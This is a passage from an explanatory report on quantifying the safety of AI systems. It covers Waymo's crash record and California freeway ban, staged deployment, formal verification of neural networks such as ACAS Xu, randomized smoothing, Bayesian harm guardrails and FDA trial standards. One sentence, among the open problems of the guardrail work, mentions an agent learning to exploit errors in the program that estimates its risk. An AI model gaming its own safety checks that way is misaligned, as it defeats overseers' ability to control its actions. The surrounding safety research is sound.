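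A safety record also depends on where and when the cars drive. The human injury rate in Waymo's comparison is 1.95 crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a comparison with the wrong city could make the same car look three times better or worse. Waymo corrects for this by giving more weight to human crashes in the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Crashes are also more common late at night, but Waymo cannot correct for the time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages. The cities in the comparison get no significant snow, so the record provides no direct evidence about driving in snow.

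The largest gap is freeways, which the human rates exclude and where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a comparison. On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* that one had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

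The 82% figure covers other roads, so this does not contradict it. But a good record under one set of conditions can be weak evidence of safety under another. Crash counts can also miss this kind of problem for a long time, because a car that enters a closed lane is counted only if it hits something or someone.

The calculation is still useful when many of its assumptions are in doubt, because it can show that a developer has too little evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list by someone who worked on the conservative Bayesian method, agrees that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong. But it argues that if a developer's miles would not support a safety claim even under ideal conditions, they certainly do not support it under real ones.

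### Starting small

Defenders of early deployment reply that nobody can collect this evidence without putting cars on the road. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) likewise warns that it may be impossible to measure safety accurately until a great many driverless cars are in use. The practical question is then how to limit harm while the evidence accumulates.

Suppose a self-driving car is twice as deadly as a human driver. In a trial of 10 million miles, it would cause about 0.1 more deaths than human drivers would. If it replaced all American driving, it would cause more than 30,000 additional deaths a year.

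Developers can expand in stages, each small compared with the record so far. For an observer with no other knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that a fleet with T failure-free miles will drive another t miles without a failure as T / (T + t). A fleet with 10 million failure-free miles has a 91% chance of driving another million without a failure, but only a 50% chance of driving another 10 million. Researchers on conservative Bayesian inference have developed this idea into "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation at each stage justifies a larger next one.

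California's rules also work in stages. Developers must test with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply for full deployment. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). That is too few miles for a statistical test of safety. Even with no injury crashes, 50,000 miles would only show that the injury-crash rate is no higher than 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's cities. The requirement can catch a very bad system, but any further assurance of safety depends on the developer's other evidence and on monitoring after deployment.

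Monitoring has to cover more than deaths. The car that is twice as deadly as a human driver would have about an 80% chance of completing its 10 million miles without killing anyone. Injuries and near misses would give an earlier warning, as long as the faults that cause them are related to the faults that kill. A car could be excellent at avoiding minor collisions and still have a rare, fatal fault at high speed.

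The approach suits cars better than airliners because most car crashes harm only a few people, and even a modest fleet produces useful data within months. An airliner failure can kill hundreds, and the fleet might be retired before it had flown enough hours for anyone to check whether it met the target.

Staged deployment also requires someone to stop it when things go wrong. Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas and suspended them in all five after California's order (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This second halt of the year followed a June recall of nearly 3,800 vehicles (Slashdot, 2026, *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely*). Before freeway service resumes, regulators will have to judge whether the next repair has worked. In Littlewood and Strigini's view, the only way to gain high confidence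 in a repair is to run the repaired system for a long time without a failure.

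## Mathematical proofs about a network's behavior

A repaired neural network has no operating record of its own, but a computer can check it before use. Formal verification starts with an *input region*, such as every combination of distance and speed within stated limits, and an *output property*, such as "the network advises a turn". A program called a solver or verifier then searches the region for an input that breaks the property.

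The search can end in three ways. The solver may find such an input, called a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it. It may establish that none exists, which proves the property for every input in the region, including those nobody would have thought to test. Or it may run out of time without an answer.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist mainly of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. If we knew which units were receiving positive numbers, analyzing the network would only require linear arithmetic, but which units receive them can change from one input to another.

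Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, work through an example with two ReLUs, a and b. Its equations are

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b.

Suppose x is how many meters a drone has drifted to the right of its course (negative if it drifted left), and y is the speed at which it steers back. The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1.

The quickest method is to track the smallest and largest values each unit can take. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows a and b to both be 1, which would require the drone to be on both sides of its course at once.

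Splitting the problem into cases avoids this. If x is zero or more, then a = x and b = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, then a = 0 and b = −x, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover the whole region, which proves the property. If the engineers had asked for a limit of 0.8, the first case would have produced a counterexample such as x = 0.9.

A network with n units can have up to 2^n cases, which for 300 units is a 91-digit number. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

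Modern verifiers avoid most of the splitting by using better bounds. When z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never above (z + 1)/2, the straight line that joins the two ends of its graph. Using this line for both units gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels because the bound tracks how both units depend on the same input. The bound proves the property without splitting.

### Forty-five networks for collision avoidance

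Katz and colleagues tested their solver, Reluplex, on an early neural-network version of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. The original lookup table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, but 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes could replace it. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height.

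Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible instructions, which are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The drone follows the instruction with the lowest score.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems. It lets units break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

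The team checked ten properties, some on a single network and others on most or all of them. The table shows six of them.

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
| Under similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
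| In two situations with the other aircraft directly ahead, the network never advises "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | Proved for 1 network | 5 hours |
| With a large height difference and "weak left" as the previous advice, the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

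Across all ten properties, Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples and timed out on 5 checks. The reported times add up to about ten days.

The counterexample for the last property in the table showed a real fault in the network, whose output differed from the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce. The team planned to retrain the network.

The 35 failures of the second property had a different explanation. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so a drone that is already turning may continue to turn even when the other aircraft is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behavior later turned out to be acceptable, so the solver had correctly found violations of a property the engineers didn't need.

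This is one side of the *specification gap*, the difference between the written property and what people care about. The other side is more dangerous, because a network can satisfy every written property and still cause harm. None of the ten properties requires the aircraft to avoid a collision. Proving that they avoid one would also require a model of how both aircraft move after the advice, which Katz and colleagues left to future work.

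### What verifiers can do in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP, which runs all of them on computers of equal cost. In 2025, 8 teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets of problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

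The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines case splitting with straight-line bounds like the one in the drone example. Vibecheck came a close second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

ACAS Xu has become an easy test. Three tools solved all 186 problems in the standard set within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. Results on other tasks were mixed.

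| Task | Parameters per network | Proofs by the winner | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs, large convolutional network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Photographs, small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
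| Photographs, networks trained to be robust | not listed | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty of a proof depends on a network's operations as well as its size. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, and the winner proved all 18 properties posed for it. The winner could not settle 77 of the 200 problems for transformers about 2,000 times smaller, because transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The people who proposed the transformer problems had removed the easy ones, so the competition's success rates don't show how often a verifier would succeed on a product submitted for approval. Even the largest network is about a fiftieth the size of LLaMA2-7B, a small language model by current standards.

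Some properties concern the stability of a control system, and others require that a larger input never produces a smaller output. For images, the usual property is *local robustness*, meaning that the network gives the same label to every image within a small distance of a particular photograph. No tool proved local robustness in any of the traffic sign cases.

A proof can leave a lot uncovered, as the chatbot problems show. One group concerns a small network that recognizes when users ask whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks the network's behavior within a box around the numbers for one sentence and some of its paraphrases. It does not check the language model, and a paraphrase that nobody included may fall outside the box.

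Local robustness has a similar limit, which fits EASA's description of formal methods as local. Ladner and colleagues give results for an image network that labels 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a verifier could prove that the label is correct and stays correct if every color value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. A customer's photograph will almost never be that close to a test image, so these exact proofs can support only a statistical claim about new photographs. That claim requires treating the test images as a random sample, which gives a lower limit of about 65.3% at 95% confidence.

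### Mistakes by the verifiers

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most of these errors came from one unfinished tool with a bug in how it reported counterexamples.

False proofs are harder to notice because the organizers accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT, which finished tenth, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for the overall winner. This may be a real advance, but the competition had little chance of catching a false proof on these problems, because the people who proposed them had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples.

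Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds at every step. Reluplex itself uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore cannot guarantee its answers.

A regulator could ask for a proof that a small, separate program can check line by line, so that nobody has to trust the verifier. The competition's organizers want to require such proofs eventually. AI systems now write very large machine-checked proofs, so producing them should take much less work. This doesn't make it easier to decide what to prove. For example, even a flawless proof of the second ACAS Xu property would have established something the engineers didn't need.

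### Certificates based on random noise

Some robustness certificates are not proofs in this sense. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) studies a method that other researchers had recently proposed, and proves the first guarantee for it that cannot be improved without knowing more about the network. The method works for networks of any size because it uses only their outputs. It makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on them all, and returns the most common label. This procedure is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it instead of the original network.

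The certificate gives a radius R. No change to the image smaller than R can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the color values. The radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower limit on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B is an upper limit on the probability that it gets any other given label. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If we only know that all other labels together have probability at most 1 − p_A, the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

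The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and changing the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud by that distance. In the worst case, all the points with other labels lie on the side it moves toward. The share of copies with the original label then falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). The share stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so the original label still wins the vote.

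Nobody can calculate the probability of a label exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label. They then label 100,000 new copies and calculate an exact binomial lower limit on that label's probability at 99.9% confidence. If 90,000 of the new copies get that label, the lower limit is about 0.897. With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then about 0.63.

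The sample size also limits the radius the method can certify. With 100,000 copies, that radius is at most about 3.8σ, even if every copy gets the same label. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all with the same label.

Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. If a company issued a million of them, up to 1,000 could be false on average. The claim is still unusually trustworthy for a statistical one, because the tester generates the noise and so knows that the samples are independent and what distribution they come from. A tester can't be as sure of this with a sample of patients or road traffic.

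On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier gave the right label with a certified radius of at least 0.5 for 49% of the images tested, and with a radius of at least 3 for 12%. A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel by 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each, but not photographing the same object from another angle, which changes the image far more.

The product also has to sample noisy copies of the image every time someone uses it. With 100 copies per image, the smoothed classifier declined to answer for 12% of ImageNet images because the vote was too close, and this fell to 1% with 10,000 copies.

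When a problem is too large for an exact proof, even some tools in the verification competition can use conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Regulators should therefore ask what a developer means by "certified".

### Guaranteed safe AI

Proving that a network gives certain advice is a long way from proving that nobody gets hurt. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a research program to connect the two in a paper called *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe its three components:

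- a *world model*, which describes how the world works and may include several competing hypotheses
- a *safety specification*, which defines the unacceptable states of the world
- a *verifier*, which checks whether an action or a policy would violate the specification.

For collision avoidance, the world model would describe how aircraft move and how quickly they respond to advice. The specification could require them to stay at least 150 meters apart. The verifier would have to show that the network's advice always maintains this separation, or that the probability of a violation is below a stated limit. The second guarantee has the same form as a regulatory threshold.

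Software agents are easier to model in some ways, because many of their actions are commands to other programs. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to apply *model checking* to agents built on language models. The developer lists the states the agent can be in and the actions that lead from one state to another. Labels mark facts that matter for safety, such as whether the user has logged in. A program then searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a forbidden state. If this model of the agent includes probabilities, the program can calculate the chance of reaching such a state.

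A bank could use this method to prove that its agent can't make a payment before the customer logs in. The proof would not show that the agent pays the right person.

### Bounding harm under an uncertain world model

Bengio and colleagues consider what to do when nobody knows which world model is right. Their system starts with a list of theories and a prior weight for each, then updates the weights as observations come in. Each theory gives a probability of harm for any proposed action, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimated probability is above a limit.

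A weighted average of the theories' estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose an action is harmless according to theories with 99.9% of the weight, while a theory with the remaining 0.1% gives a 50% chance of harm. The average is 0.05%, but if the low-weight theory is right, the true probability is 50%, a thousand times higher.

Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still credible. They rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm among the theories they keep.

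Let p be the prior weight of the true theory. If α is less than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm, however long the system runs. The proof resembles the gambling argument behind the brake-disc test. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its starting value, so the theory stays on the list. The observations don't have to be independent, which is an advantage over most guarantees from learning theory.

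The main assumption is that the true theory's prior weight, p, is nonzero. If the true theory isn't on the list, p is zero, and no choice of α satisfies the condition. Even if it is, the developer needs a lower limit on p to choose α. Suppose the prior favors theories with short descriptions, as in a compression bound, and the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe. Then p could be as low as 2^−1,000, so α would need about 300 zeros after the decimal point. The guardrail would have to account for an enormous number of theories, and some of them would probably imply that any useful action is dangerous.

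A second result, for independent observations, does not need α. It uses the theory for which the product of weight and probability of harm is highest. After enough observations, the probability of harm under that theory is at least as high as the true probability. The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough, so a regulator could not tell whether the guarantee applied yet.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if it pays out too much. There were 1,024 possible sets of payouts, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but the player earned very little. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed about as well as the simple average.

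The experiment also shows why it matters whether a threshold limits the risk of each action or of a whole game. One guardrail had access to the true theory and blocked every action with more than a 10% chance of an explosion. The machine still exploded often. A game could last 25 actions, and 25 actions with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

### Objections and replies

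In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols and models, not to the physical world. A guarantee about the world can only be as good as the model and measurements that go into it. He thought nobody has a good enough model or measurements for the threats that worry people most.

Supporters can reply that engineers already rely on calculations from imperfect models, and that a safe model doesn't have to be precise. For example, we can show that a drone stays clear of a building without predicting the wind, by allowing for any wind up to a stated speed and having the drone land if the wind gets stronger. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this kind of model, a "sound" simplification of physical laws, among its research goals but acknowledges that such models are still hard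 to build.

This reply is convincing when the harm is physical and simple to define, as in a collision. It is much weaker for harmful medical advice, because the outcome depends on the patient's body and decisions, and no one can reliably bound either.

Another reply is to verify ordinary code instead of the network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes methods that turn part of what a network has learned into such code, which is easier to verify. It compares this to a physicist who can write a program to steer a rocket but can't write down how they recognize their mother. The method is therefore most promising for tasks people already know how to specify.

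Researchers may also be able to learn the world model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that improve a predictive model as they act and build a simpler version of it for formal analysis. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure the error from this simplification. If they measure the error on sampled data, the guarantee again depends on whether the sample resembles real use.

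Bengio and colleagues are cautious about their method. Their list of open problems includes calculating the weights fast enough, turning a description of harm in ordinary language into something that can be assigned a probability, and making sure that an agent has not learned to exploit errors in the program that estimates its risk.

### From a proof to a failure rate

Suppose a solver has proved a property for every input in a region, and a regulator allows at most 1 dangerous failure in 10,000 uses. Let u be the share of uses with inputs outside the region. Let g be the share of uses in which the input is inside the region and the network satisfies the property, but harm happens anyway. Then

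failure rate ≤ u + g.

The proof removes only the failures in which the network breaks the property inside the region. It provides no information about u or g.

If engineers can show on other grounds that the property prevents the harm, g is zero and only u remains. The developer can then record inputs from real use and have a computer check whether each is in the region. If a random sample of 29,956 inputs contains none from outside the region, u is below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. This takes as many cases as an ordinary test, but each takes far less work to check because nobody has to judge whether the output was dangerous.

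A backup system further reduces the sample size needed. The product can check each input as it arrives and switch to a simpler system whenever an input is outside the region. If the backup fails on at most 1 in 100 such inputs, u can be as high as 1 in 100, and a sample of 299 inputs is enough.

If nobody can show that g is zero, testers have to look for harm in actual use, and the proof may not reduce the amount of testing they need. Suppose they allow 1 in 20,000 each for u and g, and use 97.5% confidence for each so that both limits hold together with 95% confidence. They then need about 73,800 cases without harm just to limit g, more than twice as many as for a direct test of the whole system.

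These calculations also assume that future inputs are drawn the same way as the sample. An attacker who knows the region's limits can always choose inputs outside it.

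## Drug trials

A test on real cases can put an upper bound on how often people come to harm while using a product, but it can't show whether the product caused the harm or prevented more of it. Drug regulators face this problem constantly, because many patients get better or worse for reasons unrelated to their treatment.

In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the history of the legal requirements. A 1906 law required little more than accurate labels, and a 1938 law added a safety requirement. In 1962, Congress also required companies to show in "adequate and well-controlled" trials that their drugs work.

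Under the law, there is *substantial evidence* that a drug is effective if qualified experts can conclude "fairly and responsibly" from the trials that it does what its label claims (quoted in FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, 2026). The definition sets no error rate or sample size. The FDA generally took it to mean two trials until 1997, when Congress amended the law to allow one trial plus "confirmatory evidence" if the agency considers that sufficient.

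### What a control group adds

Suppose a company gives a cold remedy to 1,000 randomly chosen people with colds, and 970 of them are well within two weeks. The exact binomial calculation shows, at 95% confidence, that the remedy "fails" for at most about 4% of such people. That bound is correct even if the remedy is sugar water, since most colds clear up within two weeks without treatment.

A controlled trial compares people who take the drug with similar people who don't. In a randomized trial, chance determines who gets the drug, so neither the patients' health nor the doctors' hopes can influence the assignment. If possible, the trial is also *blinded*, meaning that patients and doctors don't know who is taking the drug.

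A trial with eight patients shows how the statistics work. A computer randomly picks four of them to get the drug. Those four recover and the other four do not. If the drug does nothing, the same four would have recovered anyway, and the computer happened to pick them. There are 70 ways to choose four patients out of eight, so the chance of picking those four is 1 in 70, or 1.4%. This is the trial's *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this favorable if the drug has no effect.

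The calculation doesn't assume that the eight patients are a random sample of any population, whereas the tests for brake discs or chatbots are valid only if the cases come from the operating distribution. Drug companies can't draw a random sample of future patients, so they recruit volunteers and randomize the treatment instead.

The result of a drug trial applies only to the kind of people who volunteered. The FDA asks companies to choose participants who reflect the people expected to take the drug, including in age and severity of disease, and to exclude people only for scientific reasons. Whether the drug will have the same effect in everyone else is still a medical judgment, which has no confidence level.

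Some trials compare a new drug with an existing one to show that the new drug is not much worse. The FDA warns that such a result could mean that both drugs worked or neither did. Other trials use an *external control*, such as the records of earlier patients. The FDA considers these trials prone to bias but sometimes accepts them if the two groups are very similar, the outcome is objective, and the effect is too large for bias to explain.

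Waymo's comparison with human drivers uses an external control, because nobody randomly assigned trips to driverless cars. It does fairly well by the FDA's criteria, since airbag deployment is an objective outcome, Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive, and bias alone would be unlikely to produce an 82% reduction.

### One trial or two

Companies usually test drugs at a one-sided significance level of 0.025, so a drug that does nothing has a 1-in-40 chance of passing a trial. If it has to pass two independent trials, the chance falls to 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600.

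The share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on how many of the drugs entering trials work, as in the invented example of AI developers whose submissions were mostly bad. The table below assumes that a working drug has a 90% chance of passing each trial.

| Share of tested drugs that work | Useless drugs among those that pass one trial | Useless drugs among those that pass two |
|---|---|---|
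| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 73% | 7% |

Requiring a second trial also means that more good drugs fail, since only 81% of those that work will pass both. A company could instead put all the patients into one large trial and require a p-value below 1 in 1,600. A useless drug would be no more likely to pass, and a drug that works would have a 91% chance. If chance were the only source of error, one large trial would be better than two smaller ones.

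The better argument for two trials is that a p-value doesn't measure every way a trial can go wrong. Patients may guess which treatment they are getting, or those who feel worst may drop out. The FDA points out that two identical trials can share such a flaw, and that two trials of different designs may be more persuasive. The figure of 1 in 1,600 is correct only if the two trials share no flaw. Knight and Leveson found the same problem of shared flaws in software, where separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

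Accidents are a simpler case. Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* (2026) assumes that a supply failure, such as drugs stored at the wrong temperature, has a 4% chance of seriously compromising any one trial. The chance that the company is left with no sound trial is then 4% if it runs one trial and 0.16% if it runs two independent trials.

The figure also depends on how many trials the company ran. If it tests a useless drug in five trials, the chance that at least two succeed is about 1 in 170. The FDA therefore considers all the relevant trials, and a trial that finds no effect can cast doubt on the others.

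### The one-trial policy

In February 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) announced that the FDA would normally require only one trial, together with confirmatory evidence, to approve a new drug. Martin Makary was then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad ran its center for vaccines and other biological products.

They acknowledge that a second trial reduces false positives from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, but stress that these figures apply only to inert substances. Companies now usually know how a drug is supposed to work and can measure whether it affects its target in the body. Such measurements, animal studies, or trials of similar drugs can provide confirmatory evidence. They add that a second trial is no protection if both trials compare the drug with an outdated treatment or measure the wrong outcome, and that reviewers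 can examine a single trial more closely. Dropping a major trial also saves an estimated $30 million to $150 million.

The policy continued a shift that was already under way. Narayan and colleagues reviewed the new drugs the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024. In 2016, 59% of approvals were based on three or more trials. By 2024, only 6% were, and 69% were based on a single trial.

Much of the criticism was about how officials made the decision. In Al-Faruque (2026), *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, the former FDA official Peter Pitts asks what data they used and whether they consulted anyone. Richard Pazdur, who had led the agency's work on cancer drugs for many years, said the policy was one of his reasons for leaving. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the scientific criteria reasonable but wanted far more detail than a short article could provide.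 He had worked on single trials of heart drugs large enough to essentially meet the statistical standard of two trials.

BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* quotes another critic, who saw a conflict between the policy and the FDA's recent rejections of drugs for lack of evidence. European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001, but only if the results are "exceptionally compelling". In September 2026, their leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position", Clinical Supply Leader reports.

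Prasad and Makary's main argument depends on which row of the table applies, that is, on what share of the drugs that reach a final trial work. If half of them work, few drugs approved after a single trial at the usual 0.025 level would be useless. If only a tenth do, one in five approved drugs would be useless unless the confirmatory evidence ruled them out. The article doesn't estimate this share, so it doesn't show that one trial is enough. It makes a better case for judging each drug by how plausible its benefit was before the trial, which is closer to what the FDA later proposed.

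### The revised guidance

In June 2026, the FDA published a revised draft of its guidance on substantial evidence. The comment period ended on September 22, and the document was still a draft in early December. By then, both Prasad and Makary had left their posts. The draft isn't binding, and the agency plans to keep its 1998 guidance until the new version is final.

The draft describes two ways to get approval with one trial. In the first, the company has strong confirmatory evidence, usually from other controlled trials. For example, a drug already approved for the late stage of a cancer might need only one trial for the early stage. In the second, the confirmatory evidence comes from early research on the drug, and the trial has to be "highly persuasive". It should measure an important outcome, such as survival, and find consistent benefits across different groups of patients.

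This second route risks counting the same evidence twice. Early research is the reason for thinking that a drug is likely to work, so it determines which row of the table applies. Someone who has used that research to choose the row can't use it again to confirm the result. Most of the protection against a false positive therefore has to come from the trial.

The FDA treats a p-value threshold of 0.025 as a common choice that it can raise or lower. If little is known about how a drug works, a single trial at this level "may not adequately limit" false positives. If a disease is severe, rare or has no good treatment, the agency may accept a p-value above 0.025, because rejecting or delaying an effective drug would do more harm. Companies can also propose a Bayesian analysis, but must agree with the agency on the prior and the criteria for success.

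The draft contains no alternative numbers, but the table's assumptions suggest how large the adjustments could be. If only 10% of tested drugs worked, keeping useless drugs at 2.7% of those that pass would require a significance level of about 0.003. If 90% worked, a level of 0.22 would be enough. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), suggests asking the agency for examples of when it would accept a weaker result or demand a stronger one. The firm also thinks the draft may shift the burden to the FDA to justify asking for a second trial.

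Even the 5% significance threshold, the best-known number in drug regulation, is a convention. The harm done by approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one is a reason to change it.

### How many people try a drug before approval

The significance level applies to effectiveness. For safety, the FDA asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and there is no general limit on the rate of serious side effects. Regulators do have a guideline on how many people should try a drug before it is approved, *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995). It was issued by ICH, an international body that coordinates drug rules in the United States, Europe and Japan, and it covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that aren't life-threatening.

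The ICH guideline recommends giving the drug to about 1,500 people in total, with 300 to 600 of them treated for six months and 100 for a year. ICH concludes that if none of the 100 has a serious side effect, there is "reasonable assurance" that at most 3% of patients would have one within a year. The 3% figure comes from the rule of three, and the same calculation works for the other groups.

| People treated | Upper limit if nobody has the side effect | Chance of seeing at least one case if it affects 1 in 1,000 |
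|---|---|---|
| 100 for a year | 3% | 10% |
| 300 for six months | 1% | 26% |
| 600 for six months | 0.5% | 45% |
| 1,500 for any length of time | 0.2% | 78% |

These are weak guarantees. If a million people took the drug for a year, a rate of 3% would mean 30,000 serious side effects. ICH accepts that trials before approval won't characterize side effects rarer than 1 in 1,000. It calls the choice of 100 people largely a judgment, based on what is practical and what such a group could detect, and doesn't explain why 3% is low enough.

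Even if one of the 1,500 has a stroke, the drug may not have caused it. A placebo group would help identify the cause, but ICH notes that longer studies often have no concurrent control group. The evidence is therefore weakest for harms that take many months to appear.

The guideline calls for more people if the drug's benefit is small, if healthy people will take it to prevent disease, or if similar drugs have a known rare danger. It allows fewer if the disease is rare.

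Practice is close to these numbers. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) covers 200 medicines that the European Union approved from 2000 to 2010. Before approval, half of the 161 standard medicines had been given to 1,708 people or fewer, and half of the 39 medicines for rare diseases to 438 or fewer. These totals include everyone who took at least one dose, even healthy volunteers. About 80% of the medicines for long-term use met the guideline's targets.

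A side effect that none of 1,708 people had could still affect up to 1 in 570, or up to 1 in 146 if only 438 people were tested. Meeting a limit of 1 in 10,000 would require testing a medicine in nearly 30,000 people without a case, but only 19 of the 200 medicines had been tested in more than 5,000. Duijnhoven and colleagues recommend a modest increase in the size of long-term studies, from a few hundred people to between 1,000 and 1,500. If no one had a particular side effect in a year, the upper limit on its frequency would then fall from 3% to between 0.2% and 0.3%.

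### A ceiling on heart risk

The FDA once set a numerical limit on a specific risk. Before 2008, a company could get a diabetes drug approved by showing that it lowered blood sugar. The trials were usually short and tended to exclude people who already had heart disease, according to *The Landscape of Glucose-Lowering Therapy and Cardiovascular Outcomes*. But heart disease is the main cause of death in people with type 2 diabetes.

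In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined the results of many trials of rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, and found 43% more heart attacks among those who took it. About 36 in 10,000 people in the control groups had a heart attack, so the drug appeared to cause only about 15 more per 10,000. Duijnhoven and colleagues estimate that a single trial would need about 60,000 people to detect such a difference reliably, which is 35 times as many as typically take a standard medicine before it is approved.

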